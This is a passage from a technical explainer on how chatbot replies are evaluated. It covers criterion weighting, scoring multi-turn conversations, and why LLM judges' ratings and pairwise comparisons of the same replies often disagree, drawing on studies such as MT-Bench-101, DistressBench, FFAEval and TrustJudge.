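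Learned weights can adapt to the request. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *SaMer*, had three graduate students choose which of 42 criteria mattered for each of 36 kinds of request, such as creative writing or medical advice. GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies on the relevant criteria. Given a new request, the SaMer model predicts which criteria apply, scores the reply on each and chooses weights that add up to 1. Training on about 135,000 pairs adjusted the weights until the replies that had won overall had the higher totals.

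Learning the weights from raters' overall verdicts saves the evaluator from choosing them, but the model then reproduces the priorities behind those verdicts. If raters care too little about factual errors, as in the study by Hosking and colleagues, the learned weight on accuracy will be too low. A model that predicts people's preferences well can therefore be a bad guide to what a medical chatbot should do.

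A minimum score prevents one quality from making up for another. If the evaluator requires at least 3 for accuracy, the warm reply fails however kind it is. But a strict judge or a small error near the limit can change the result. Sunkavalli applied a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 to essays. With one strict LLM judge, 56% of all the essays failed despite having human scores high enough to pass. After an adjustment based on 100 essays with human scores, this fell to 10%, but another 16% passed when they should have failed. An evaluator should therefore compare the judge's scores with human scores before setting a minimum.

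The evaluator can also report the scores for each criterion without a total. These would show that the warm reply is kinder and the cold one more accurate, and readers could apply their own priorities. One reply still clearly wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Otherwise there is no winner, which is inconvenient for anyone ranking systems on a leaderboard or for a developer who has to pick one.

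### What do judges do when the rubric gives no weights?

Many rubrics list criteria but give no rule for cases where each reply wins on some of them. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (November 2026), Pan, Xia and colleagues tested whether LLM judges pick a winner anyway. They generated simple tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units, and pairs of answers that a program could check. The five criteria were correctness, completeness, format, conciseness and the use of a required word. In one pair, both answers were correct, but only A was complete and only B was concise.

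The main test used 4,200 pairs of answers. In 2,566 pairs, one answer was better on some criteria and worse on none. In 289, the answers were equal on every criterion, and in the other 1,345, each answer was better on at least one criterion. To rule out mistakes in reading, the judges saw only which answer had met each criterion, not the answers themselves. They were instructed to call a conflict "underdetermined" and not to use weights or majority votes.

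Six open models, with reasoning switched off, made no mistakes on the pairs without a conflict. But they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts, depending on the model. The researchers then swapped the order of the two answers. In 577 cases, a model picked the same answer in both orders, and that answer had always won on more criteria. The models behaved as if all the criteria had equal weight, which the instructions had forbidden.

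Reasoning almost eliminated this error. In a similar test with reasoning switched on, three open models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements of conflicts. A stronger model, GPT-6.1-sol, also followed the rule when it read the answers themselves, picking no winner in any of 400 judgements of conflicts. But when the instructions didn't say how to handle conflicts, it picked a winner in 176 of the 400. In 119 of those 176, it didn't state the assumption behind its choice.

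When a rubric leaves out a weight, picking a winner may still be reasonable, as a person might do the same. But the developer can't tell whether the verdict came from the rubric or from the judge's own priorities. Better reasoning doesn't fix this, because the judge can't work out the missing weight from the rubric.

Even a clear rule doesn't help if the judge scores the criteria differently from people. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of chatbot replies on which four raters had all reported the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They told the judges to pick a winner only if there was no conflict. GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 judgements, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. In those cases, the judges had applied the rule correctly to their own scores, which showed no conflict.

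An evaluator who can't justify exact weights can use a range and name a winner only if the same reply wins at every weight in the range. In the quarrel example, weighting accuracy from 0.4 to 0.6 gives no winner, but the cold reply wins if the range is 0.55 to 0.8. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on four criteria and also named an overall winner. In 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons, one chatbot was better on some criteria and worse on none, so weights were unnecessary. When raters in these comparisons had also picked an overall winner, they chose the other chatbot only 0.9% of the time.

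Allowing each criterion any weight from 0.2 to 0.4 settled another 2.5% of the comparisons, mostly those that one chatbot had won on three criteria and lost on the fourth. In 3.9% of these, the result differed from the rater's overall winner. The evaluator can also protect a critical criterion by raising its maximum weight. When the maximum for trust, ethics and safety was 0.55, a chatbot that lost only on that criterion no longer won automatically.

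These figures may understate how often conflicts occur, because the same people judged the criteria and the overall winner, and the halo effect could have made their judgments agree. In MultiPref, another dataset of human comparisons, raters' own criterion scores favored a different reply from the one they chose overall in only 0.6% of 2,707 cases. When the researchers used the average scores of three other raters instead, this rose to 28.8%. Either the raters saw different qualities in the replies, or some chose a winner first and scored the criteria to match.

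### Are more criteria worth the cost?

Using more criteria can take more time and money, produce scores that repeat each other and give a false impression of precision. The time depends mainly on how often people judge. Finch and colleagues found that rating a whole conversation on eight qualities took a median of 2.8 minutes, and comparing conversations on the same eight took 4.4. Rating every reply on those qualities took 19.9 minutes per conversation, and marking the final set of ABC-Eval behaviours took 15.2. Adding a few criteria for the whole conversation therefore takes little time, unlike judging every reply. For LLM judges, separate requests multiply the cost. Inspect Evals estimates 10–20 requests for each HealthBench conversation.

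Scores that rise and fall together add little information. If k scores on the same scale all have a correlation of r with each other, their average is only as steady as the average of this many unrelated scores:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With five criteria and a correlation of 0.93, the result is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.93), or 1.06, so the five scores carry hardly more information than one. An evaluator can check for this in a small trial and merge criteria whose scores never differ. In the study by Finch and colleagues, most of the ABC-Eval behaviours strongly related to quality added distinct information, while ratings of whole conversations overlapped much more. But a high correlation isn't always a reason to drop a criterion. Accuracy and empathy scores may match in most conversations, and the evaluator may still need both to catch the rare reply that is kind but wrong.

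False precision is harder to avoid because a judge's reliability can differ between criteria. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found reliabilities of 0.66–0.89 for helpfulness and complexity on one dataset, but only 0.40–0.68 for coherence. No model was acceptably consistent on every criterion. A total such as 3.74 hides these differences, so an evaluator should report the uncertainty of each criterion's score.

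Repeated scoring reduces random variation but doesn't correct a judge that is too strict or too lenient. Sunkavalli's 12 judges scored the same essays three times each, and their average scores still differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000.

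## What changes when the conversation has many turns?

In a longer conversation, each reply affects what the user says next, so two systems are soon answering different messages. An evaluator also has to decide whether to judge every reply or the whole exchange, and how to combine several scores into one.

### How do two conversations drift apart?

Suppose the woman who quarrelled with her friend continues both conversations. Reply A asked what she most wants her friend to understand, so she writes, "That I felt forgotten." Reply B gave her a text to send, so she writes, "I sent it. She's read it but hasn't answered." The next reply in conversation A has to help her put a feeling into words, and the next reply in B has to calm her while she waits. A judge comparing these two replies is comparing answers to different messages, and B's may look worse only because its message was harder to answer.

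This problem is milder for ratings. Some systems will face harder messages than others, but each score still refers to one reply and the message it answered. The systems also cause some of the drift. If B's advice made the quarrel worse, a judge of the whole conversation should count that against B.

Chatbot Arena avoids part of the problem by sending the user's next message to both systems, but that message may fit only one system's reply. Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *FFAEVAL*, give the example of a person who asks three chatbots for their favourite singer. One names Michael Jackson, and the person asks all three why they love him. The other two have never mentioned him, so they are likely to give a confused answer and lose again. Ma and colleagues call this cascading bias. When each chatbot kept its own history, the one that people preferred in the first turn was significantly more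 likely to win later turns. A better chatbot would also tend to win both early and late, so this result doesn't prove bias.

### What happens if the evaluator fixes the conversation?

One remedy is to write the user's messages in advance, so that every model receives the same ones. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) does this for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, of which 419 have several user messages, nearly always three. Each of 25 models answers the messages in order, with its own earlier answers in the history.

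Scripted messages don't change in response to the chatbot's replies, though. In the quarrel example, the woman's second message says she and her friend haven't spoken since, which sounds odd if the chatbot never asked. Rein and colleagues tried 18 conversations on four models and found that at least 90% of the scripted messages still made sense. But a scripted user can't become more desperate in response to a cold reply, so the test can't show how a model would handle that.

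A stricter remedy also keeps the chatbot's earlier replies the same for every system. *MT-Bench-101* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 1,388 conversations with 4,208 turns. GPT-4 wrote the conversations, and five people screened each one. To test a system on the third turn, the evaluator gives it the first two exchanges as written and scores only its new reply. This keeps the conversation from drifting and prevents one bad reply from affecting the next.

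The drawback of a fixed history is that a model can imitate the good replies in it. Bai and colleagues tested ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, on two kinds of task. Its scores rose over the turns when it had the fixed history and gradually fell when it had its own earlier replies. In real use, a model continues from its own replies, so a fixed history can hide a decline that a test of long conversations should find.

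A language model can also play the user and respond to whatever each chatbot writes. VERA-MH, an earlier test of crisis support, does this with characters that clinicians designed. But the conversations then diverge again, and the results depend on how convincingly the model plays a person. ChatMatch, an older method, uses the chatbots under test as each other's users. Ma and colleagues found that these conversations often ran out of content. ChatMatch's ranking of five English chatbots also put six of the ten pairs in the opposite order to human ratings. Those chatbots were tiny by current standards, so newer models may make better users.

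### Can one person talk to several systems at once?

Ma and colleagues propose FFAEval, which keeps a real person in the conversation and gives all the systems one shared history. The person writes a message, every system answers it, and the person picks the best answer without knowing which system wrote it. That answer enters the shared history, and the person replies to it. If the person picks B's draft text in the quarrel example, A has to continue as if it had written the draft.

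A system earns a point each time it is picked, and its total determines its rank at the end of the conversation. TrueSkill, a method built to rank Xbox players, then combines the rankings from many conversations.

Twenty students tried FFAEval and two other methods on five English and five Chinese chatbots. A separate group rated conversations with the same chatbots, and Ma and colleagues treated the order of the average ratings as correct. The table shows how many of the ten pairs each method put in the wrong order, and how long people took to judge 2,000 replies:

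| Method | Wrong pairs, English | Wrong pairs, Chinese | Minutes, English | Minutes, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFAEval | 0 | 0 | 250 | 300 |
| Chatbot Arena's method | 2 | 1 | 665 | 500 |
| Ranking single replies | 2 | 2 | 415 | 335 |
| Ratings (the reference) | – | – | 530 | 500 |

With so few chatbots, one or two wrong pairs are weak evidence. The Arena method in this test also used Elo scores, which depend on the order of the votes, so drifting conversations may not explain all its errors. Ma and colleagues tested the shared history more directly by removing it and leaving the rest of FFAEval unchanged. FFAEval then put two of the ten Chinese pairs in the wrong order, and its correlation with the ratings fell from 0.986 to 0.878.

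Rankings based on only one or two turns didn't match the final order, no matter how many conversations Ma and colleagues included, because some chatbots gave good first replies but did badly later.

When systems share a conversation history and the person picks another system's reply, a weak system can build on a better conversation than it would have produced. Its own mistakes are often left out of the history, so a tendency to contradict itself is hard to spot. The person also has to read every system's reply, which is manageable with five systems but not with fifty.

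### How do turn scores become a conversation score?

Suppose a judge gives a chatbot's four replies 9, 9, 3 and 8 out of 10. The third reply blamed the woman for missing her own dinner, and the fourth apologised and gave good advice. Another chatbot gets a 7 for every reply. The rule for combining the scores decides which conversation was better:

| Rule | 9, 9, 3, 8 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | Better conversation |
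|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.25 | 7 | First |
| Lowest turn | 3 | 7 | Second |
| Final turn | 8 | 7 | First |
| Number of turns won | 3 | 1 | First |
| One overall judgement | Up to the judge | Up to the judge | Depends on how much the mistake matters |

Taking the mean of the ratings for each reply lets good replies make up for a bad one. That works for a chat about films, where the user can ignore one poor suggestion, but not for a conversation in which a single reply could do harm.

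MT-Bench-101 scores a conversation by its lowest-scoring turn, because one failure can ruin a conversation whose turns depend on each other. To check this rule, Bai and colleagues had five experts rate 100 whole conversations from 1 to 10. GPT-4 scored each reply, and the lowest score in a conversation agreed with the experts 87% of the time, compared with 75% for the average score. The experts agreed with each other 80% of the time. They were judging whether the chatbot had met the requirements of a task, which may favour using the lowest score.

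Scoring a conversation by its lowest-rated turn also penalises long conversations. If each reply has a 10% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad reply is 34% in a conversation with four replies and 65% in one with ten. One harsh score from an unreliable judge also lowers the result as much as a real failure does. An evaluator who uses this rule should therefore compare conversations of equal length and check the lowest scores by hand.

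DistressBench scores only the final reply, using a rubric of about ten weighted yes-or-no items for each conversation. A model that gives a crisis line number in its second reply but not in its last gets no credit for it. Rein and colleagues also tried a looser rule that gives credit for an item met in any reply. On 1,500 items from multi-turn conversations, this change flipped 202 of the LLM judges' verdicts, 193 of them from fail to pass. Some models gained more than others, so the choice of rule affects the models' ranking as well as their scores.

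The judges agreed more closely with clinicians under the final-turn rule, with a kappa of 0.81 against 0.61. But Rein and colleagues had told the clinicians to grade the final reply, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the rule is right. The researchers also looked at 120 multi-turn conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis but left out a required step towards getting help. In 25 of them, the model had suggested some form of human help earlier but didn't repeat it at the end. Whether it is fair to fail the model in those cases depends on whether a person in crisis would remember the earlier advice.

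Another option is to add up what each turn contributes. He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*, do this for conversations in which the user is looking for information. A program turns each sentence of a reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how much the sentence reduces uncertainty about the user's question:

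gain from a turn = ½ × log(uncertainty before the turn / uncertainty after it)

Here uncertainty means the volume of possible meanings that remain, which the program calculates from the numbers. A relevant new sentence shrinks it a lot, while a repeated one shrinks it much less. The conversation's score is the sum of the gains from all its turns, and it matched people's choice of winner in 84% of cases on MT-Bench and 66% on Chatbot Arena. But the score can never go down. A false answer that is relevant to the question raises it just as a true one would, so the reply that blamed the woman would not lower the first chatbot's score.

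A single overall judgement needs no formula for combining ratings of individual replies, because the judge can decide how much each reply matters and whether a later apology made up for a bad one. But the judge may give more weight to whatever came last. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had people mark each of a chatbot's six replies and then rate the whole conversation. Marks on the later replies generally predicted the overall rating better than marks on the earlier ones. This may be a bias towards recent replies, or later replies may reveal more than an opening greeting does.

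Suppose a judge weights later turns more heavily, giving the four turns weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Scores of 9, 9, 3 and 8 then have a weighted average of 6.8, which ranks the conversation below the one with four 7s. The same scores in the order 8, 3, 9 and 9 have a weighted average of 7.7, which ranks it above.

### Which differences did each method detect?

In their main experiment, Smith and colleagues at Facebook's AI lab and Duke University compared several evaluation methods on the same chatbots. They paired BlenderBot, which had 2.7 billion parameters, with a version that could give shorter replies, a version with only 90 million parameters, and a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit but not further trained on conversations. The chatbots are now obsolete, but the design is still useful because each pair differed in one known way.

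They used three procedures:

- In turn-by-turn comparisons, a person chatted with two systems at once and picked the better reply after every message. The chosen reply became part of a shared history.
- In whole-conversation comparisons, people read two finished conversations side by side and picked the better speaker.
- In ratings, a person chatted with one system, marked each reply yes or no on three qualities, and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on each quality at the end.

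The table shows how often BlenderBot won when people were asked which system they would prefer to talk to. For the ratings, Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew a score at random for each of the two systems and counted how often BlenderBot's was higher.

| BlenderBot against | Turn-by-turn comparison | Whole-conversation comparison | Marks on each reply | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version with shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
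| Smaller version | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Version without conversation training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Comparisons were much better at showing the difference in length, probably because a longer reply is obvious beside a shorter one. Turn-by-turn comparisons were best at showing that the model without conversation training was worse, because its replies often didn't fit the context and a person in the middle of a conversation notices that at once. Judgements of whole conversations showed the subtle difference in model size slightly better than turn-by-turn comparisons did.

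The turn-by-turn figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Smith and colleagues chose the scoring that separated the systems most clearly. They left out the first turn and counted each conversation as a win for the system that won more turns. Counting every turn equally lowers the three figures to 63%, 48% and 80%. Also, larger win rates are better results only if BlenderBot was the best system, as the researchers expected.

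Comparing only the first replies can mislead an evaluator. BlenderBot won only 26% of first-turn comparisons with its smaller version, perhaps because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often. It won 40% of first turns against the version with shorter replies, but more than 70% of the fifth and sixth. An evaluator who compared only first turns would have picked the other system both times.

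Turn-by-turn comparisons took an average of 5.7 hours for each pair of systems and each question, and whole-conversation comparisons took 6.0. Ratings took 4.4 hours per system for all three questions and both kinds of score. Comparing two systems on all three questions would therefore take about 17 hours with turn-by-turn comparisons, 18 with whole-conversation comparisons and 9 with ratings. These totals depend on how many judgements the researchers collected, so they don't measure how long each method needs to reach a reliable answer. The time needed for a reliable answer depended on the pair of systems and roughly followed the pattern in the table.

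Ratings also varied from day to day, so Smith and colleagues had to collect them for all four systems at the same time. A developer who compares a new system's ratings with last month's scores may be measuring a change in the raters.

### Why is finer judging not always better?

Scoring every reply should reveal more than scoring the conversation once, but only if judges can score single replies consistently. The three clinicians in DistressBench couldn't. They labelled 492 replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and recorded whether each was fit to send. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send, compared with 0.64 when the same clinicians applied the rubric to final replies.

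The labels for each reply were also much vaguer than the rubric. Clinicians can easily check whether a reply gives a crisis line number, but "safe" could mean that it contains nothing harmful or that it does enough to protect the user. Kappa can also exaggerate disagreement when one verdict dominates. On rubric items about moralising, for example, the clinicians agreed 85.9% of the time, but kappa was only 0.21 because nearly every reply passed. If they labelled most replies safe, this effect may help explain the kappa of 0.03.

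Single replies are also hard to judge because their value depends on what comes next. Reply A in the quarrel example asks a question and gives no advice. It is a good reply if the chatbot's next reply uses the woman's answer, and a poor one if the chatbot just keeps asking questions. A judge who scores reply A immediately has to guess which will happen.

Rein and colleagues withdrew the labels for single replies and used none of them in their scores. Without these labels, it is unclear why models met 68.5% of the weighted rubric items in conversations with several turns but 74.2% in those with one. The models may get worse as a conversation goes on, but the longer conversations may also be harder or have more demanding rubrics. Reliable labels for each reply could have helped separate these explanations.

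The experiment by Smith and colleagues is also consistent with this. They compared three pairs of systems on three questions, and in all nine combinations the overall rating separated the systems more than the marks on each reply did, although the same people gave both. The marks were yes or no, while the rating had five levels, so the coarser scale may explain part of the difference. Averaging the two, with five to ten times as much weight on the rating, showed significant differences slightly sooner than the rating alone.

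Finer-grained judging works better when the question is narrow, as it did when Finch and colleagues had raters mark self-contradictions. Raters can point to a contradiction, but they have to set their own standard for what counts as "safe" or "engaging".

### Can LLM judges find the reply that went wrong?

Evaluators can also use both levels. *TD-EVAL* (2025), a method for chatbots that carry out tasks such as booking a hotel, rates single turns and compares whole conversations. The ratings can show where a chatbot failed, and the comparisons can show which chatbot did better overall. According to He and colleagues, TD-EVAL improved agreement with people's preferences on MultiWOZ and Tau-Bench, two collections of such tasks. But turn ratings help a developer only if the judge correctly identifies the turn where the chatbot failed.

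*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting mistakes. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations, with both conversations in a pair about the same machine-learning paper, biomedical study or company annual report. In one conversation, a single chatbot reply had one of seven flaws, such as contradicting an earlier reply, forgetting an instruction or inventing an answer. In the other, the chatbot faced a similar difficulty and handled it well. For example, if the flaw was an invented answer, the user in the good conversation also asked something the document didn't cover, and the chatbot admitted that it didn't know.

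An LLM judge had to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw, and got credit only if all three were right. A judge that guesses the better conversation will be right half the time, so the other two answers help show whether it found the real problem.

Tang, Liu and colleagues treated each attempt as a match between a judge and a pair of conversations. The judge won if it got all three answers right, and the pair won otherwise. A Bradley-Terry model then put the judges' abilities and the pairs' difficulties on one scale. Among 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959 points and GPT-5.5 second with 1867, while the small open model gpt-oss-20b came last with 762.

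Some flaws were much harder to identify than others. The median difficulty was 1525 points when the chatbot failed to ask what an ambiguous question meant, but 849 when it refused a question it could have answered. GPT-5.4 mini, a mid-range judge, had 1342 points. Under the chess rating formula, it would get about 26% of typical pairs with the first flaw fully right and about 94% of those with the second. Weak judges also labeled too many flaws as evasiveness, and the worst one chose that label 42 percentage points too often.

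GPT-5.5 had an advantage as a judge because it had written the conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller set instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus rose from 11th to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98).

Because the flaws are planted, the correct answer is known in advance, which is rarely possible with real conversations. The researchers still removed 17 of the 120 pairs they checked by hand because the flaw was ambiguous or the label was wrong. Planting flaws also makes the task artificial, since a real conversation may contain several small problems or none that people agree on.

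Disorganisation was the flaw that depended most on degree, and it was also the hardest to plant. GPT-5.5 had to bury a reply's main point without changing any facts. A mild version still read as a clear answer, and a stronger one tended to drop or distort a fact, which turned it into a different flaw. The automatic check that each conversation followed its plan rejected 130 of the 174 pairs with this flaw, and only 30 reached the final test. RankJudge therefore tests whether judges can find a clear mistake more than whether they can notice that a conversation has become slightly less clear or kind.

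## Do comparisons and ratings of the same replies pick the same winner?

In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, BlenderBot tied with its smaller version in turn-by-turn comparisons but received higher overall ratings. But people judged different conversations under each method, so the results may differ because the chatbots did better in some conversations than in others. A stricter test uses the same replies for both methods. If a judge rates reply A 7 and reply B 8 but picks A when the two appear side by side, at least one of those answers is a poor guide to which reply is better.

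### How often do people's ratings and comparisons conflict?

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this with people and GPT-3.5 as judges. The judges rated single replies from Alpaca-7B, a small, now obsolete model, from 1 to 7. Separately, they compared pairs of its replies to the same prompt, picking a winner or calling them equal. Both sets of instructions told judges to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers then converted the ratings into wins, losses and ties.

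For 500 pairs, they combined the judgements of three people under each method:

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: reply 1 wins | Comparison: reply 2 wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: tie | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% | 40.8% |
| Ratings: reply 1 wins | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% | 29.1% |
| Ratings: reply 2 wins | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| Total | 30.9% | 32.0% | 37.1% | 100% |

Comparisons and ratings gave the same verdict on 40.6% of the pairs. Agreement was about as low with GPT-3.5, at 42% of some 42,000 pairs.

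A conflict rate of about 60% sounds as if the two methods usually contradict each other, but most of the conflicts involve a tie. The paper doesn't give the following figures, but they can be worked out from its table:

Opposite winners: 7.8 + 6.4 = 14.2% of pairs

Tie under one method only: 12.4 + 15.1 + 8.2 + 9.3 = 45.0% of pairs

Same winner, when both methods picked one: 27.3 / 41.5 = 66%

So people's ratings and comparisons pointed in opposite directions on only about one pair in seven. Still, 66% is not much better than the 50% that guessing would give. Chance-corrected agreement for the whole table is also low. The agreement expected by chance is

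0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 = 0.33

which gives

kappa = (0.406 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.11

The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives a kappa of 0.06. GPT-3.5 picked opposite winners on only 8.9% of pairs, but mainly because it produced so many ties (57.4% of pairs by rating and 47.1% by comparison).

Some of the human ties may come from rounding. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between raters, they averaged three people's ratings and rounded the result to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 4.7 and 5.3 would both become 5 and count as a tie.

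### Is the method the cause, or just the change of people?

One group of 13 people rated the replies, and a different group of 13 compared them. The conflicts in the table are therefore between different groups of people, and some would have appeared even if both groups had used the same method.

Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one person's comparison matched the majority verdict of three others. They gave half credit when only one side called a tie, and agreement was 62.7%. Scored the same way, agreement between ratings and comparisons in the table above is 40.6 + 45.0 / 2 = 63.1%. So switching from ratings to comparisons produced about as much disagreement as switching from one person to the majority of three others.

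The two figures aren't quite comparable. The table compares one group of three with another, and two groups should agree more closely than a group and an individual because averaging reduces individual errors. The method may therefore have added some conflict, but much less than the headline figure suggests.

Comparisons and ratings also conflicted more often when the two replies had similar ratings, as expected from ordinary error. The ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when both methods picked the same winner and 1.28 points when they picked opposite winners.

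### Can the method change which system looks better?

Conflicts on single pairs might cancel out over hundreds of prompts. Bansal and colleagues tested this by training one reward model on GPT-3.5's comparisons and another on its ratings. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 replies to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model picked the reply it scored highest. People judged the chosen replies against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using either comparisons or ratings.

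Under comparisons, a randomly chosen Alpaca reply won 33.9% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate:

| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Training on comparisons looked twice as useful as training on ratings when people compared the replies, but that advantage disappeared when people rated them. The ratings-trained model then led by 0.7 points, which is far too small a difference to mean anything with 553 prompts, so people's ratings don't show that either model was better.

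The reversal was clearer when the researchers used a different kind of reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge. The system trained on comparisons led 47.3% to 43.9% under comparisons but trailed 42.0% to 47.7% under ratings. The reward models learned from ratings and comparisons in different ways, which could explain part of the reversal. So the researchers also converted the ratings into wins and losses and trained both models with the same procedure. Each system still did better under the method that supplied its training data.

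GPT-3.5 therefore seems to have given some feature of the replies more weight in comparisons than in ratings, and the system learned to provide it. A developer who trains a chatbot on comparisons and then tests it only with comparisons may overestimate the improvement, so a gain that also appears in ratings is more convincing.

### Do newer LLM judges agree with themselves?

*TrustJudge*, from September 2025, tested newer judges on 10,800 pairs of replies to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. It counts a conflict whenever the scores and the comparison give different results, including when only one of them gives a tie. With scores from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts conflicted on 23.32% of pairs and GPT-4o's on 27.95%.

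These rates are less than half of GPT-3.5's, but the newer judges also had easier pairs to compare. The replies came from models as different as Alpaca-13B and GPT-4o, which meant many pairs had an obvious winner. Bansal and colleagues used replies from a single model, and even GPT-4 had a conflict rate of 50% on them.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, show how much the closeness of the replies matters. They gave 13 LLM judges two sets of replies to the same 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different ability each wrote one reply. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The judges rated each reply twice, and the researchers checked whether the reply with the higher average also won the direct comparison:

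| Judge | Agreement, easy set | Agreement, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.1% | 20.2% |

If neither method ever produced a tie, a judge that guessed would reach 50%. The figures for the hard set are below 50%, so many of these conflicts probably involve ties as well. People also struggled with the close replies in this set. When two people compared the same hard pair in opposite orders, their verdicts conflicted 33.2% of the time.

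*TrustJudge* also looks for contradictions among the comparisons themselves. These occur when A beats B and B beats C but A doesn't beat C, or when A ties with B and B ties with C but A and C don't tie. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, 15.22% of sets of five replies contained at least one such contradiction. When the researchers settled unclear verdicts by combining the judge's probabilities from both orders, this fell to 4.40%. For sets of four replies, it fell from 7.23% to 1.94%.

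That is a large improvement in consistency, but it is weak evidence of better accuracy. Most of the contradictions involved ties, and Luce's coffee cup example shows that even a careful judge will produce the second kind if they can't detect small differences. A method that produces fewer ties will tend to remove these contradictions whether or not it picks better winners. The share of Llama's comparisons that matched the human-checked verdicts rose only from 80.42% to 81.61%.

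### Do ratings hide differences that the judge can see?

*TrustJudge* attributes conflicts between ratings and comparisons mainly to lost information. A five-point scale can force a tie between two replies that the judge could tell apart in a comparison. To reduce this loss, *TrustJudge* has the judge score replies from 1 to 100 and uses probability-weighted scores.

With Llama-3.1-70B, probability weighting and a longer scale together reduced the conflict rate from 23.32% to 14.89%. Probability weighting alone reduced it to 17.08%, and the longer scale alone to 17.94%. This is good evidence that coarse scores caused some of the conflicts. But GPT-4o's conflict rate fell only from 27.95% to 22.60%, so about four-fifths of its conflicts remained.

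More detailed scores can also create conflicts between ratings and comparisons. In a smaller test with three other judges, conflicts fell by less than 3 percentage points on average, but Qwen2.5-7B's conflict rate on writing tasks rose from 20.95% to 30.00%. One likely reason is that finely graded scores rarely tie, so they conflict with almost every comparison that ends in a tie.

Coarse rating scales also can't explain why a judge's ratings and comparisons sometimes pick opposite winners. Suppose a judge thinks reply A is worth 4.4 and reply B 3.6. Rounding both to 4 hides A's lead but can't put B ahead. Rounding can therefore explain many of the conflicts that involve ties, but a judge who rates B higher and then picks A must have made an error or judged the replies differently the second time.

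*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* provides the strongest evidence that ratings miss real differences. When GPT-5 gave two replies the same rating but their reference scores differed, its comparisons were right 78.5% of the time. Its ratings were about as accurate when they picked a winner (75.2%), so GPT-5 could evidently tell many of the tied replies apart. A longer scale would not have helped much, because GPT-5 left most of the 101 possible scores unused.

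### Do comparisons invent differences?

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) argues the opposite, that comparisons produce winners when the replies hardly differ. It used 29 pairs of good replies, each pairing one from GPT-4o-mini with one from GPT-4o. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and rated each reply 50 times on a 10-point scale.

The flip rate, the study's measure of instability, is the share of runs that didn't give the most common verdict. If a judge picks A 40 times, B 8 times and a tie twice, the flip rate is 10/50, or 20%. The mean was 13.6%, but the medians were only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so most verdicts were steady and a minority were very unstable. For each judge, 8 of the 29 pairs had a flip rate above 20%, and one pair reached 56%. Yet the average rating gaps, mentioned earlier, were only 0.19 and 0.36 points.

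The paper concludes that comparisons can exaggerate differences that don't exist. That is plausible for the least stable pairs, but small rating gaps don't prove that the replies were equally good. Both sets of replies averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for a larger gap. The gaps were also bigger than chance alone would produce. Repeated ratings of the same reply had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so an average of 50 has a standard error of

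0.60 / √50 = 0.085

By that estimate, two equally good replies would typically score about 0.1 points apart. The observed gaps were roughly two to four times as large, so the judges probably saw a slight difference in many pairs.

The paper's significance test doesn't settle this either. It checks whether one model's replies scored higher overall, and it showed no clear difference. That could happen even if one reply in every pair was better, as long as each model wrote the better one about half the time.

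The flip rates are a rough guide at best, because they come from 29 pairs and two small, older judges from one company. The pairs were also deliberately close. In the GPT-5 results, comparisons were 66.3% accurate when the reference scores differed only slightly and 94.1% accurate when they differed a lot. This suggests that one comparison of two similar replies is weak evidence, but better than chance.

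### Does each question make judges look for different things?

Ratings and comparisons may also conflict because they draw the judge's attention to different qualities. Suppose a rater sees only reply A in the quarrel example. The rater naturally checks whether it answers the woman's question, and gives it a 5 because it doesn't. Reply B answers her and gets a 7. When the same rater sees both replies together, B's lack of sympathy stands out beside A's warmth, and the rater picks A. The rater can be careful both times and still weigh the same qualities differently.

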